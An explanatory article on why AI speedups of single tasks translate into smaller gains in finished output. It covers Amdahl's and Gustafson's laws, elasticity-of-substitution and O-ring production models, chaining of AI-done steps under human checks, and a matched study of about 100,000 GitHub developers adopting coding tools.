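# Why task-level AI speedups overstate end-to-end production gains

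## Task speed and finished output: the basic arithmetic

After software developers adopt AI coding agents, which write and edit code on instruction, they change about eight times as many lines of code as before but publish about 20% more releases, the packaged versions of a program that users install. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured both changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, five to seven months after adoption. Film-making, publishing and scientific research have similar gaps of varying size, where one step gets several times faster but the finished product arrives only a little sooner or in slightly greater numbers.

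A task here is one step of a job that a person could hand over separately, such as drafting a function or colouring a frame. A production process is the whole chain of tasks from deciding to make something to having it ready to use. The task speedup, s, is how many times faster one step goes with AI than without it, so a step that took three hours and now takes 18 minutes has s = 10. The end-to-end gain is the change in finished output, or in the time or cost of finishing it, counting every step. People call both "productivity", which causes much of the confusion.

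### Four meanings of "more productive"

Throughput is the number of units a team finishes per week. Lead time is how long one unit takes from start to finish. Cost is what the team spends per finished unit, and value is what the finished units are worth to the people who wanted them. A single improvement can raise some of these and lower others, as the example of a hypothetical two-person team shows.

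A programmer needs two and a half days to write a feature, and a colleague needs one day to review it. In a five-day week the programmer writes two features, and the reviewer checks both with three days to spare. Then an AI tool cuts the writing to half a day, a task speedup of 5. The programmer can now write ten features a week, but the reviewer can still check only five. Review has become the bottleneck, the step whose capacity limits the output of the whole process, and unreviewed features pile up at five a week. After four weeks the programmer slows to the reviewer's pace, and the pile stays at 20. Suppose customers asked for two of the five features finished each week, worth $10,000 each, and the other three are worth $2,000 each.

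| | Before AI | With AI, 20 features waiting | With AI, no pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput per week | 2 features | 5 features | 5 features |
| Lead time | 3.5 working days | about 21.5 working days | 1.5 working days |
| Labour per feature (both on full salary) | 5 person-days | 2 person-days | 2 person-days |
| Value per week | $20,000 | $26,000 | $26,000 |

Throughput rises by 150% and value by 30%. Labour cost per feature falls by 60%, before the price of the tool. A customer who asks for a feature today waits six times as long as before. If the programmer had kept to the reviewer's pace from the start, the wait would be less than half as long as before.

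Lead time depends on the size of the pile between the two steps as well as on throughput. Little and Graves (2008) state in *Little's Law* that, in a steady system, the average number of items inside equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. In their example, a chip factory starts 1,000 silicon wafers a day and has 45,000 in process, so a wafer takes 45 days on average. If the pile holds 20 features and five leave it each week, the average wait is four weeks.

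DORA, a research programme on software delivery, classes lead time as a measure of throughput. Harvey's *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* defines lead time as the time from when a developer commits a change (saves it to the project's shared record) to when the change is running in the live product. This excludes the time spent writing the change, so a tool that only makes writing faster can't directly improve lead time, and can worsen it by sending more changes into the same review.

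Value is the hardest of the four to measure, and people's sense of their own speed is a poor guide to it. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked them in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

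### Amdahl's law

For a single job whose steps follow one another, a short formula gives the gap. Take the total time before AI as 1. One step takes a share p of that time, and everything else takes 1 − p. AI makes the step s times faster, so the step now takes p/s, while the rest takes as long as it always did. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s. The speedup of the whole job, S, is the old total divided by the new one:

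S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If one step of a ten-hour job takes three hours, and AI does that step ten times faster, the step takes 18 minutes and the whole job takes 7.3 hours. The job is then 10/7.3, or about 1.37, times as fast. Even if the step took no time at all, the other seven hours of work would limit the speedup to 10/7, or about 1.43. In general, if the step takes up a share p of the job's original time (here 0.3), speeding it up can make the whole job at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast.

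| Time share of the step (p) | Step 2 times faster | Step 10 times faster | Step takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.90 | 20 |

When a step takes a small share of the total time, making it ten times faster captures nearly all of the possible benefit. In the ten-hour job, the faster step now takes up 4% of the working time, and doubling its speed again would raise the overall speedup from 1.37 to only 1.40. Cutting the other seven hours by a tenth would raise it to 1.52. When the step's original share is 95%, overall speed keeps rising substantially as the step gets much more than ten times faster. Readers can therefore conclude very little from a reported tenfold speedup unless they know the step's share of the total time.

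An article from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, estimates that writing code is about 20% of a developer's job and concludes that automating it perfectly would give "only" a 20% speedup. Strictly, it would cut the time by 20%, which makes the work 1.25 times as fast. The difference between the two percentages is small here but grows with the share of work automated, since cutting the time by 50% doubles the speed. *Between Spark and Silicon*, a 2026 paper on AI in chip design, applies a tool 20 times faster to the same 20% share and calculates an overall speedup of 1.235 times. It uses this calculation to argue against a faulty extrapolation and leaves open how large AI's overall gains may be.

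The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer then at IBM, although his paper contains no equations. Amdahl (1967) argued against the idea that the future lay in machines with many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in production runs were "data management housekeeping", and that fraction had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping had to run in sequence, so extra processors would not speed it up. If the housekeeping is not reduced, a 40% share caps the overall speedup at 2.5 times. Amdahl allowed that a dedicated machine might halve the housekeeping but thought it unlikely to cut it to a third, and he put the limit at five to seven times the sequential rate. These limits match the formula, which gives a ceiling of 5 if 20% of the original work remains sequential and 7 if a seventh does.

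The formula can also be rearranged as p = (1 − 1/S)/(1 − 1/s) to estimate p, the share of the original time spent on the faster step, from the overall speedup S and that step's speedup s. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a post by the blogger muratbuffalo about the GitHub study of the same name, does this with commits as the faster step and releases as the whole process. The implied share is about 35%, which would limit the overall speedup to near 1.5 times. Using lines of code instead of commits gives a share of 19%. None of these counts measures time, so the exercise is more useful for illustrating the formula than for describing how developers spend their week.

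### Five reasons for the gap

Amdahl's arithmetic accounts for the steps that AI leaves alone. Cases since 2022 show four more reasons beside that one.

- Unchanged steps. A coding tool may do nothing for documentation, testing or release. The O'Reilly article extends the point to the whole company: a product that the marketing department isn't ready to sell gains little from earlier code.
- New checking work. In the model that Demirer and colleagues use, AI output counts for nothing until a person has reviewed it, unless the step is fully automated. One hour of checking added to the ten-hour job cuts its speedup from 1.37 to 1.20, and 2.7 hours wipe out the gain.
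- Queues. Faster production upstream sends more work to the same few reviewers. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds that some of this work comes back for correction and joins the line again.
- Easier tasks chosen for AI. People reach for AI where they expect it to help, as METR (2026) notes in an analysis of coding-agent transcripts. The transcripts leave out the tasks people did without AI, so the time savings in them probably overstate the saving across a whole job.
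- Limits outside the process. AI research needs computing power as well as researchers' labour, a point Kwa (2026) makes about the AI company Anthropic. New apps and books, for their part, compete for an audience whose free hours have not grown.

### What the law assumes

Amdahl's formula describes steps done one after another. Much real work isn't done that way, as *Between Spark and Silicon* acknowledges of its own example. Elapsed time depends on the longest chain of dependent steps, on shared equipment, and on when people are free. Speeding up a step outside that chain does not make the work finish sooner.

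The formula also assumes that a unit of output has the same quality before and after AI. Kwa gives two reasons to doubt this for code: AI may use more lines for the same function, and researchers may now produce code so marginal that they would never have written it by hand. The formula can also understate the gain. If a studio spends its saved hours on better effects and delivers the film on the original date, the formula gives a speedup of exactly 1.

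The arithmetic also assumes that each step's share of the total time stays fixed. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026), a paper on computer architecture, lists a fixed split between serial and parallel work among the assumptions that no longer fit modern machines. The assumption fails for human work too, because people rearrange their days once one step takes less time, and AI tools spread to steps they could not do a year earlier. A time share measured in 2022 may therefore be a bad guide to 2026.

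The most disputed assumption is that the list of tasks is fixed. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reports on three physics programs run on a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. The serial parts took 0.4 to 0.8% of the time, which would limit the speedup to roughly 110 to 200 under Amdahl's formula, but the Sandia team got speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. Gustafson argued that, outside academic research, hardly anyone uses a bigger machine to run the old problem. They run a finer simulation in the same time, so the parallel part of the program grows while the serial part stays about the same size. If the hours are fixed and the work expands, the gain is (1 − p) + p × s, where p is now the share of time the fast step takes after the speedup.

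In the ten-hour job, a worker who keeps spending three hours in every ten on the fast step completes work that would once have taken 0.7 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 times as long. For the same worker and tool, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.37 times, because it holds the amount of work fixed. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same contrast to AI agents: Amdahl's law limits their speedup on a fixed problem, but people can also use them to take on more routine problems in the same time.

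The figure of 3.7 is a real gain only if someone wants the extra work. METR (2026), in a note on how people switch tasks once they have AI, gives an example that illustrates both formulas without naming them. An engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (bundles of code submitted for review), each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request. The same work now takes six hours, a gain of 33%, which matches Amdahl's formula with p = 0.5 and s = 2. If the engineer still splits the day evenly between documents and pull requests, they finish four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours before, so the gain is 50%, which matches Gustafson's formula.

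The gain in value lies between these two figures, provided the engineer spends time where it is worth most and correctly judges how much the tool helps. METR warns that neither condition can be safely assumed in practice. The range also widens as tools improve, so the arithmetic alone gives a less precise estimate. In a second version of the example, where pull requests become five times faster, the lower figure is 67% and the upper one 200%. Where the gain falls within that range depends on how well additional pull requests make up for documents that nobody had time to write, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

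## Economic models of production with bottlenecks

Amdahl's law assumes that a job needs a fixed amount of every step. Economists use a more general model, in which extra output from one step can partly make up for a shortage at another. They try to estimate how much it can make up for, and forecasts of AI's effect on finished output depend heavily on that estimate.

### The elasticity of substitution

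A bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, so a factory with no frames can't build any bicycles, however many wheels it has. Frames and wheels are complements. Many bakers treat butter and margarine as substitutes and buy more margarine when butter gets more expensive. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the price of butter rises 1% relative to margarine and a bakery cuts its ratio of butter to margarine by 3%, σ is 3. The bicycle factory buys two wheels per frame at any price, so its σ is 0.

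Economists call inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When an input gets cheaper and the others are substitutes for it, producers use so much more of it that its share of their budget rises. If the inputs are complements, producers use only a little more of the cheaper one, so its share of the budget falls and the other inputs take up most of the cost.

The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function is the standard formula for output when σ stays the same whatever the quantities. For one step that AI speeds up and everything else the product needs, it is:

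Y = [θ·X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−θ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is finished output, X is the amount that the AI-assisted step produces, and L is the amount of everything else. All three equal 1 before AI, so Y = 1.2 means 20% more output. The output elasticity θ is the percentage by which output rises when X rises by 1% from that starting point.

When σ is 0, the formula becomes Y = min(X, L), the Leontief function, and output equals whichever input is scarcer, as with frames and wheels. When σ is 1, it becomes Y = X^θ · L^(1−θ), the Cobb-Douglas function. Each doubling of X then raises output by the same percentage, so output has no ceiling, however small the fixed amount of L. A modeller who picks Cobb-Douglas for convenience has therefore ruled out bottlenecks by assumption. In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) makes this point about a well-known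 model that describes AI speeding up its own development and uses σ = 1 within each sector.

Most work probably lies somewhere between the two cases. Computers invert matrices very quickly, as Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Additional inversions have some value if they let a researcher try several ideas instead of one, but little value if the researcher has no ideas to try.

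### Two situations with different limits

Whether a faster step helps the rest of the job depends on how the saved hours are used. The two-person team in the earlier example finished only five features a week with AI because the programmer could not review. If the programmer could also review, each feature would take 1.5 of the team's ten person-days a week, and the team would finish about 6.7 features a week.

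Suppose first that hours can go wherever they are worth most, as they can for one person doing the whole job or a firm whose staff can do any step. The step takes a share p of the time before AI, and AI makes it s times faster. The best new division of hours is the one at which an extra hour adds the same amount of output at either step. Solving for it gives the uplift, U:

U = [p·s^(σ−1) + (1−p)]^(1/(σ−1))

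*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives an expression of the same form for an economy in which firms divide labour and machines among many tasks. The expression reduces to Amdahl's law when σ is 0 and approaches s^p as σ approaches 1.

When a three-hour step in a ten-hour job becomes ten times faster, Amdahl's law implies that output per hour rises by a factor of 1.37 and the step takes 4% of working time. If the elasticity of substitution between steps (σ) is 0.5, output per hour rises by a factor of 1.58 and the step takes 12% of the time, because some extra output from it is worth having. If σ is 1, the factor is 2.0 and the worker still spends 30% of the time on the step.

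The formula also narrows the range for METR's engineer, whose gain from doing pull requests twice as fast lay between 33% and 50%. If the engineer does best by splitting the day evenly between pull requests and documents both before and after AI, σ is 1 and the gain in value is 41%. Under the same assumption, doing pull requests five times as fast raises the gain to 124%.

In many organisations the hours can't move. The reviewers are a separate group with their own training, or the scarce input is computing power, which no programmer can supply by working longer. L then stays at 1 and only X rises. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term with X in it shrinks towards zero as X grows. Even infinite speed at the step leaves output no higher than:

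maximum gain = (1−θ)^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1/2 the exponent is −1 and the limit is 1/(1−θ), the bound associated with the economist Charles Jones. Autor states the general version, taken from Jones's work with Christopher Tonetti, and applies it to software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP. At σ = 1/2, unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer. Faster progress in coding tools can't change that figure because it is already calculated for infinite speed, but a different σ or a larger share for software would.

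Jones's bound has the same formula as Amdahl's ceiling, 1/(1−p), but the two rest on opposite assumptions. Amdahl's law assumes that saved hours can move to other steps but that one step's output cannot replace another's. Jones's bound assumes that the hours stay where they are and that the extra output partly makes up for the shortage elsewhere. For the ten-hour job, the formulas for finite speedups also match, and both give 1.37.

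The table gives the gain in finished output when the faster step had a 30% share before AI (p = θ = 0.3).

| σ | Hours can move: step 10 times faster | Hours can move: infinite speed | Other inputs fixed: step 10 times faster | Other inputs fixed: infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Leontief) | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.46 | 1.61 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
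| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.00 | no limit | 2.00 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, letting the worker move hours between steps raises the ceiling to 1/(1−p) times its level with fixed inputs, here 1.43 times, because at infinite speed all the worker's time goes to the remaining steps. At σ = 1 with a tenfold speedup, being able to move hours brings no benefit, because the original split of hours is still the best one.

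The bottom half of the table also shows that the gain depends heavily on σ, which economists know only roughly. For software, Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25 from their GitHub data. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5, but it is for capital and labour across industries, not for two steps of one job. With other inputs fixed, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 nearly triples the gain from a tenfold speedup, from 13% to 37%. Small speedups don't help economists choose between these values, because the gain from making a step 1% faster is about 0.3% whatever σ is, a result known as Hulten's theorem. Economists need large speedups to tell complements from substitutes, and until recently few steps of office work had sped up that much.

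Under the same formula, gains can arrive late even when automation proceeds steadily. At σ = 1/2, making half of all work infinitely fast doubles output. Making 90% of it infinitely fast raises output to ten times its original level, and 99% to a hundred times. Jones concludes that growth will speed up substantially only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links".

### O-ring models, in which quality multiplies

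Both formulas consider how much each step produces, while Michael Kremer's 1993 paper "The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development" considers how well people do each step. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, even though the shuttle's other parts worked. In the simplest version, each step has a quality between 0 and 1, such as the chance that it is free of serious error, and the value of the finished product is all the qualities multiplied together.

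If a product takes ten steps, each done at a quality of 0.95, and these qualities multiply, it is worth 0.95^10, or about 0.60, of what a flawless one would be worth. Making one step perfect raises this to only 0.63. AI that does a step faster but less well can lower the product's value. If quality at that step drops from 0.95 to 0.85, the value falls from 0.60 to 0.54, and the time saved has to make up for losing about a tenth of the value.

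Because the steps multiply, improving one also adds more value when the others are good. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), which models a firm's output as the product of its workers' outputs, uses this property to study how workers sort themselves among firms. The property also means that the same AI tool can be worth several times more in one organisation than in another. Raising one step from 0.95 to 1 adds 0.046 to the value if the other nine are at 0.99, but only 0.007 if they are at 0.8.

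In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add the worker's time to this model. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, and more time on a task improves the result. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed hours on the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the examples of a manager who no longer does the scheduling and can prepare better for a hard negotiation, and a radiologist who hands off routine triage and spends more time on diagnosis.

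*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (from the newsletter aleximas) models h hours divided equally among n tasks, so each task gets h/n hours. After machines take over k tasks, each remaining task gets h/(n−k) hours. If quality is proportional to time, the quality of each remaining task rises by a factor of n/(n−k), and these factors multiply across the n−k tasks.

A worker with five tasks and a 40-hour week gives each task eight hours. A machine takes over one task and does it exactly as well as the worker did. The other four now get ten hours each, and the quality of each improves by 25%. Output is the product of the task qualities, so it rises to 1.25^4, or 2.44 times what it was. Output would still rise with a worse machine, as long as the machine's quality was more than 41% of the worker's original quality.

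The example also shows why firms may adopt AI for several tasks at once. Suppose the worker originally produces 1 unit of output, and renting a machine for any one task costs 1.7 units.

| Tasks automated | Hours per remaining task | Output | Output minus rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.44 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 4.63 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 20 | 6.25 | 1.15 |

One machine alone loses money, but two together make a profit because the second improves work that the first has already made more valuable. A firm that tested the machines one at a time would reject them all. If the rent fell slightly, or the machines got slightly better, other firms might go from no automation to automating two or three tasks at once. Gans and Goldfarb find that adoption can jump in this way even when machine quality improves smoothly.

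These gains look implausibly large because they depend on the assumption that quality keeps rising in proportion to time. A contract that gets twice the attention is rarely twice as good. In Kremer's version, quality can't exceed 1, and the effect is much smaller. Suppose a machine does one of the ten steps from the 0.95 example perfectly, so each of the other nine gets a ninth more time. If that cuts each step's error rate in the same proportion, from 5% to 4.5%, the value rises to 0.66 instead of 0.63. The focus mechanism roughly doubles the machine's benefit, which is still modest.

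A count of finished units can understate what AI has done. A lawyer who uses the saved hours to spend longer on each case finishes no more cases, but clients may get better advice. How often this happens is an open question. Gans asks for records of how people spend their time before and after adoption, measures of how well they do the tasks they keep, and evidence on whether firms adopt tools in bundles.

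### Chains of steps with a single check

If AI's output always needs a human check, handing a step to AI saves the work of doing it, but someone then has to check the result. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) study what happens when AI does several consecutive steps and a person checks only the end result. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. The data scientist could ask AI to do each of the three middle steps separately and check each result, or ask it to do all three and check only the report.

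In the model, making a product requires completing all its steps in a fixed order, and a firm wants to minimise the human time this takes. A person can do a step by hand or have AI attempt it, spending t hours on prompting and checking for each attempt until one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected time is t/q. When AI does a chain of steps, t is the time needed to check only the last one. A longer chain therefore avoids more checks, but each attempt is more likely to fail because AI must get every step right. The expected time for a chain is t divided by all the steps' success probabilities multiplied together.

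This can make it worthwhile to give AI a step that it does badly. In one of the paper's examples, three steps take a person 25, 6 and 8 hours. AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time, and checking its work takes 25, 3.5 and 4 hours. If each step is considered separately, only the last is worth giving to AI, which cuts the total from 39 hours to 35.4. If AI does all three and the person checks only the last, the expected total is 15.6 hours. The middle step takes less time by hand on its own, but doing it by hand would break the chain of AI steps and bring back 25 hours of work on the first step. A forecast that added up the savings step by step would predict a speedup of 1.1, although the firm could achieve 2.5.

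The order of the steps matters too. Demirer and colleagues consider a job with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds of step alternate, AI is not worth using on any of them, and the work takes 28 hours. When the two steps that AI does fairly well are adjacent, the firm chains them, and the total falls to about 24 hours. AI exposure, measured as the share of a job's steps that AI could help with, is 50% in both cases.

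The part of their analysis most relevant to forecasting is what happens as AI improves. In their example, a workflow has a hard step that takes six hours by hand and an easy step that takes eight. Checking the easy step takes four hours. AI quality is a single number, α. The AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard step with probability α^11. The following results use the arrangement that takes the least time at each level of quality.

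| AI quality (α) | Success at the hard step | Cheapest arrangement | Total hours | Speedup of the easy step on its own | Speedup of the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | under 0.1% | both steps by hand | 14.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 2% | AI does the easy step | 11.7 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 0.90 | 31% | AI does the easy step | 10.4 | 1.80 | 1.34 |
| 0.95 | 57% | AI does both, one check | 7.4 | 1.90 | 1.89 |
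| 0.98 | 80% | AI does both, one check | 5.1 | 1.96 | 2.75 |
| 1.00 | 100% | AI does both, one check | 4.0 | 2.00 | 3.50 |

The arrangement changes at a quality (α) of about 0.92. Total hours start to fall much faster at that point, though they do not drop suddenly. Raising α by 0.01 saves about three minutes of human time just below that point and about 75 minutes just above it.

This is the main theoretical argument against a constant discount, a rule such as "half of any task speedup reaches the finished product". In this example, the rule fails between α = 0.90 and α = 0.98, where the speedup of the whole job doubles while the speedup of the easy step rises only from 1.80 to 1.96. Up to α = 0.90, the rule works well. The whole job becomes 20% faster when the easy step is 40% faster, and 34% faster when the easy step is 80% faster. Someone relying on those figures would expect little from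 further improvement, because the easy step can never be more than twice as fast as it was originally.

Amdahl's law still holds when the share of the work that AI does changes, but its formula takes that share as given. The CES formulas have the same limitation. With a fixed θ and a σ below 1, each further speedup adds less than the one before, so a forecaster who fits such a curve to past data will predict a levelling-off and miss any reorganisation of the work. Demirer and colleagues compare the pattern to that of steam, electricity and computers, which brought modest gains until firms rebuilt production around them.

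A low σ for a whole industry can also hide a lot of reorganisation. In the chaining model, each firm combines steps in fixed proportions, so its σ is 0. Under some further assumptions, the whole economy still behaves like a CES function with σ between 0 and 1, because different firms find AI worthwhile at different prices. We can't tell from the aggregate σ how any firm arranges its steps, or therefore how close those firms are to a threshold.

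The size of the jump depends on the assumption that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step. That may be reasonable for a chart whose errors are obvious, or for a proof that a computer can verify. It is less reasonable for a long report, where the reader may have to go back to the data to check a number. The paper acknowledges that checking time could grow with the length of the chain, and argues that chaining is still worthwhile if the extra checking takes less time than the added step would on its own. If checking the whole chain took as long as checking every step separately, most of the advantage would disappear. The model also treats failures at different steps as independent and assumes that the person catches all of them. It therefore omits the damage from early errors that the final check misses, which could be large in practice.

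### Evidence for chaining

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps of a job AI does and in what order people do them. They took about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Using records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, they identified 13% of these tasks as ones people were already giving to AI. O*NET does not list tasks in order, so they had a language model put them in the most plausible sequence. They also used a catalogue of business processes, such as procurement and order management, in which practitioners had written down the order of 13,482 steps in 525 groups. To find out whether AI did these steps, they had to match them to similar O*NET tasks, and they classified only 4% as AI work.

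Steps done by AI do cluster. Unbroken runs of these steps averaged 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, both higher than in 1,000 random shuffles of the steps. But the runs were still very short, so most of the AI use in these data consisted of isolated tasks.

The authors then compared similar tasks in different occupations. A task was about 11 percentage points more likely to be AI work if the task next to it was too. Differences between types of occupation explained part of this gap. When the authors controlled for those differences, or compared only tasks of the same detailed type, the gap fell to 4 to 6 points, which is still sizeable against an overall rate of 13%. Tasks two places away made no detectable difference, as expected if chains are short.

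The evidence is weaker on whether scattered steps hold back the use of AI. Business processes whose AI-suitable steps were more spread out had a smaller share of their work done by AI, even when the number of suitable steps was the same. In the October revision of their paper, Demirer and colleagues found no clear effect among occupations, though they had reported one in a February 2026 version. They suggest that the effect shows up only where practitioners recorded the real order of the steps. This is plausible, but the data on AI use are also rougher for the business processes.

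All these results are correlations. Neighbouring tasks may resemble each other in ways that the exposure labels miss, which would produce clusters without any saving on checks. The data also don't show whether anyone checked the work between steps, so they can't distinguish a chain from a row of separately checked tasks. And because they record AI use at only one stage of its development, they can't be used to test the sudden acceleration in the model. That would require measuring the same workflow, from first step to finished product, across several generations of AI tools.

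## Writing and releasing software: a study of 100,000 GitHub developers

Software is one of the few fields where that measurement is possible, because GitHub keeps dated records of the stages between writing code and releasing it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (May 2026), Demirer and colleagues used these records to study more than 100,000 developers who adopted one of three successive kinds of AI coding tool. They also used confidential data from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, on who used GitHub's AI tools and when.

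### Six layers and three generations of tools

The study divides software production into six layers, each built from units of the layer below.

| Layer | What it is | What the study counts each week |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lines of code | The text of the program | Lines added or deleted |
| 2. Files | The documents that hold the code | Different files changed |
| 3. Commits | Related changes saved together with a short description | Commits made |
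| 4. Pull requests | Requests to merge changes into the project's main version | Pull requests opened |
| 5. Projects | Repositories, each holding one project's code | Different repositories the developer committed to |
| 6. Releases | Numbered versions packaged for users | Repositories with a new release, out of those the developer worked on in the past 12 weeks |

Part of the fall between layers may come from how the study defines the top two. The fifth layer counts the projects a developer touched, so someone who does three times as much work on a single project shows no increase. The sixth counts all releases of any project to which the developer made even one recent commit. If a large shared project publishes a version every month, one member's faster coding will hardly change that count.

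The first generation of tools was autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines as a developer types. GitHub launched its version, Copilot, in June 2022. Supervised agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, became common in early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent edits several files and runs tests while the developer watches and approves the changes. Autonomous agents followed in May 2025. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's coding agent can work on an assignment alone on a remote computer and return a finished pull request. Some products can now work either supervised or autonomously.

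Autocomplete acts only on the first layer, where it makes a person faster at writing code. Supervised and autonomous agents both act on the first four layers, but autonomous agents take over more of the work. Supervised agents write code and edit files themselves, subject to the developer's review, and help the developer prepare commits and pull requests. Autonomous agents produce everything up to and including the pull request. None of the three acts directly on the top two layers.

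### Comparing adopters with developers from a year earlier

Developers tend to try a new tool when they start a busy period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the tool with work they would have done anyway. To avoid this, Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who had never adopted any of the tools. The match had to have opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. For tools whose users they identified from Microsoft's records, both people had to have made a commit and opened a pull request in the corresponding week. They chose the qualifying developer whose total commits over the previous 11 weeks were closest to the adopter's.

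They then divided each person's weekly output by that person's average over those 11 weeks and compared each adopter's change with their match's. Economists call this a matched event study because it counts weeks from an event, in this case adoption, instead of using calendar dates. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30, after an initial burst of experimentation had died down.

Taking the matches from the year before avoids two problems with a same-year comparison group. By 2025 many developers were using AI without leaving any trace on GitHub, so the group might have included AI users. Those who still avoided the tools may also have been less active in general. However, the method counts anything else that changed between the two years as an effect of the tool.

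This is probably a minor problem for commits. A general trend would raise output gradually, but adopters' commits stayed level with those of the developers they were matched with until adoption, then jumped. Releases, however, rose slowly over the following months. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the delay between writing code and shipping it, but a general trend would produce much the same pattern.

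*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. The study followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects, and compared them with 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity during the same period. Reviews became faster and less detailed after adoption, but they did in the comparison group too. Coding effort stayed about the same. Some developers in the comparison group may have been using AI privately, which would hide a real effect, so this result doesn't refute the larger study.

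As a further check, Demirer and colleagues ran their analysis on two tools without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra collaboration features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run. The study identifies Docker users by a particular file in their projects, much as it identifies Claude Code users. If adopters of these tools also became more productive, the method might be detecting busy periods rather than the effect of AI.

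### Results by layer

The table shows the percentage increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, with standard errors in brackets. Two standard errors either side of an estimate give roughly its 95% confidence interval.

| Layer | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | GitHub Pro (no AI) | Docker (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 (18) | 741 (19) | 658 (75) | 179 (81) | 183 (31) |
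| Files | 51 (5) | 187 (4) | 52 (4) | 26 (16) | 68 (6) |
| Commits | 36 (3) | 109 (3) | 34 (2) | 14 (11) | 23 (4) |
| Pull requests | 11 (3) | 65 (2) | 72 (6) | −23 (15) | 22 (4) |
| Projects | 14 (2) | 26 (1) | 14 (0.4) | 4 (6) | 4 (2) |
| Releases | 10 (4) | 20 (3) | not measured | 8 (15) | 12 (5) |

The column for autonomous agents gives the agents' own output as a percentage of what the developer produced before adoption. It has no comparison group, because agents produced nothing before anyone adopted them.

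Demirer and colleagues report that all three generations together bring 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. They add separate estimates to get these totals. For commits, the estimates are 36%, 109% and 34%. But the estimates come from different groups of developers. Those who adopted autocomplete did so in 2022 and had averaged 18 commits a week beforehand, compared with about six for those who adopted agents.

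The total for releases adds together only the effects of autocomplete and supervised agents, because the study can't separate the releases that autonomous agents contributed to. The 20% probably includes some of the autonomous agents' effect, since about three quarters of the adopters behind that figure had taken up an autonomous agent.

All these figures are averages of individual percentages, which give an occasional coder the same weight as a prolific one. If one developer goes from 2 commits a week to 4 and another from 50 to 55, the average increase is 55%, but together they make only 13% more commits. The difference is large in this study. Demirer and colleagues also split the users of supervised agents into ten equal groups by their earlier output, separately for each layer:

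| Group, by earlier output | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth of ten | 220% | 91% | 86% | 35% |
| Eighth | 52% | 36% | 36% | 17% |
| Ninth | 14% | 25% | 26% | 10% |
| Tenth (most active) | −3% | 12% | 9% | −1% |

The researchers report that the gains shrink from layer to layer at all activity levels. Their figures support this for most developers but not for the most active fifth, who did not write much more code to begin with. An eightfold rise in code is therefore a poor guide to what a team of busy professionals would experience.

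The release figures are the least certain. The method divides by earlier output, so Demirer and colleagues had to leave out anyone without a release in the 11 weeks before adoption. That removed nearly nine in ten of those who adopted agents, including anyone who started releasing software only after adopting AI.

The estimates for individual tools are even less certain. Claude Code users had 29% more releases, with a 95% range of about 17% to 41%. Users of GitHub's supervised agent had an estimated 1% more, with a range from 15% fewer to 17% more. The estimated difference for Codex users is close to zero, with a range of about 9 percentage points either way, although they changed nine times as many lines of code and opened 62% more pull requests. The study can't establish whether these differences come from the tools or from the people who chose them.

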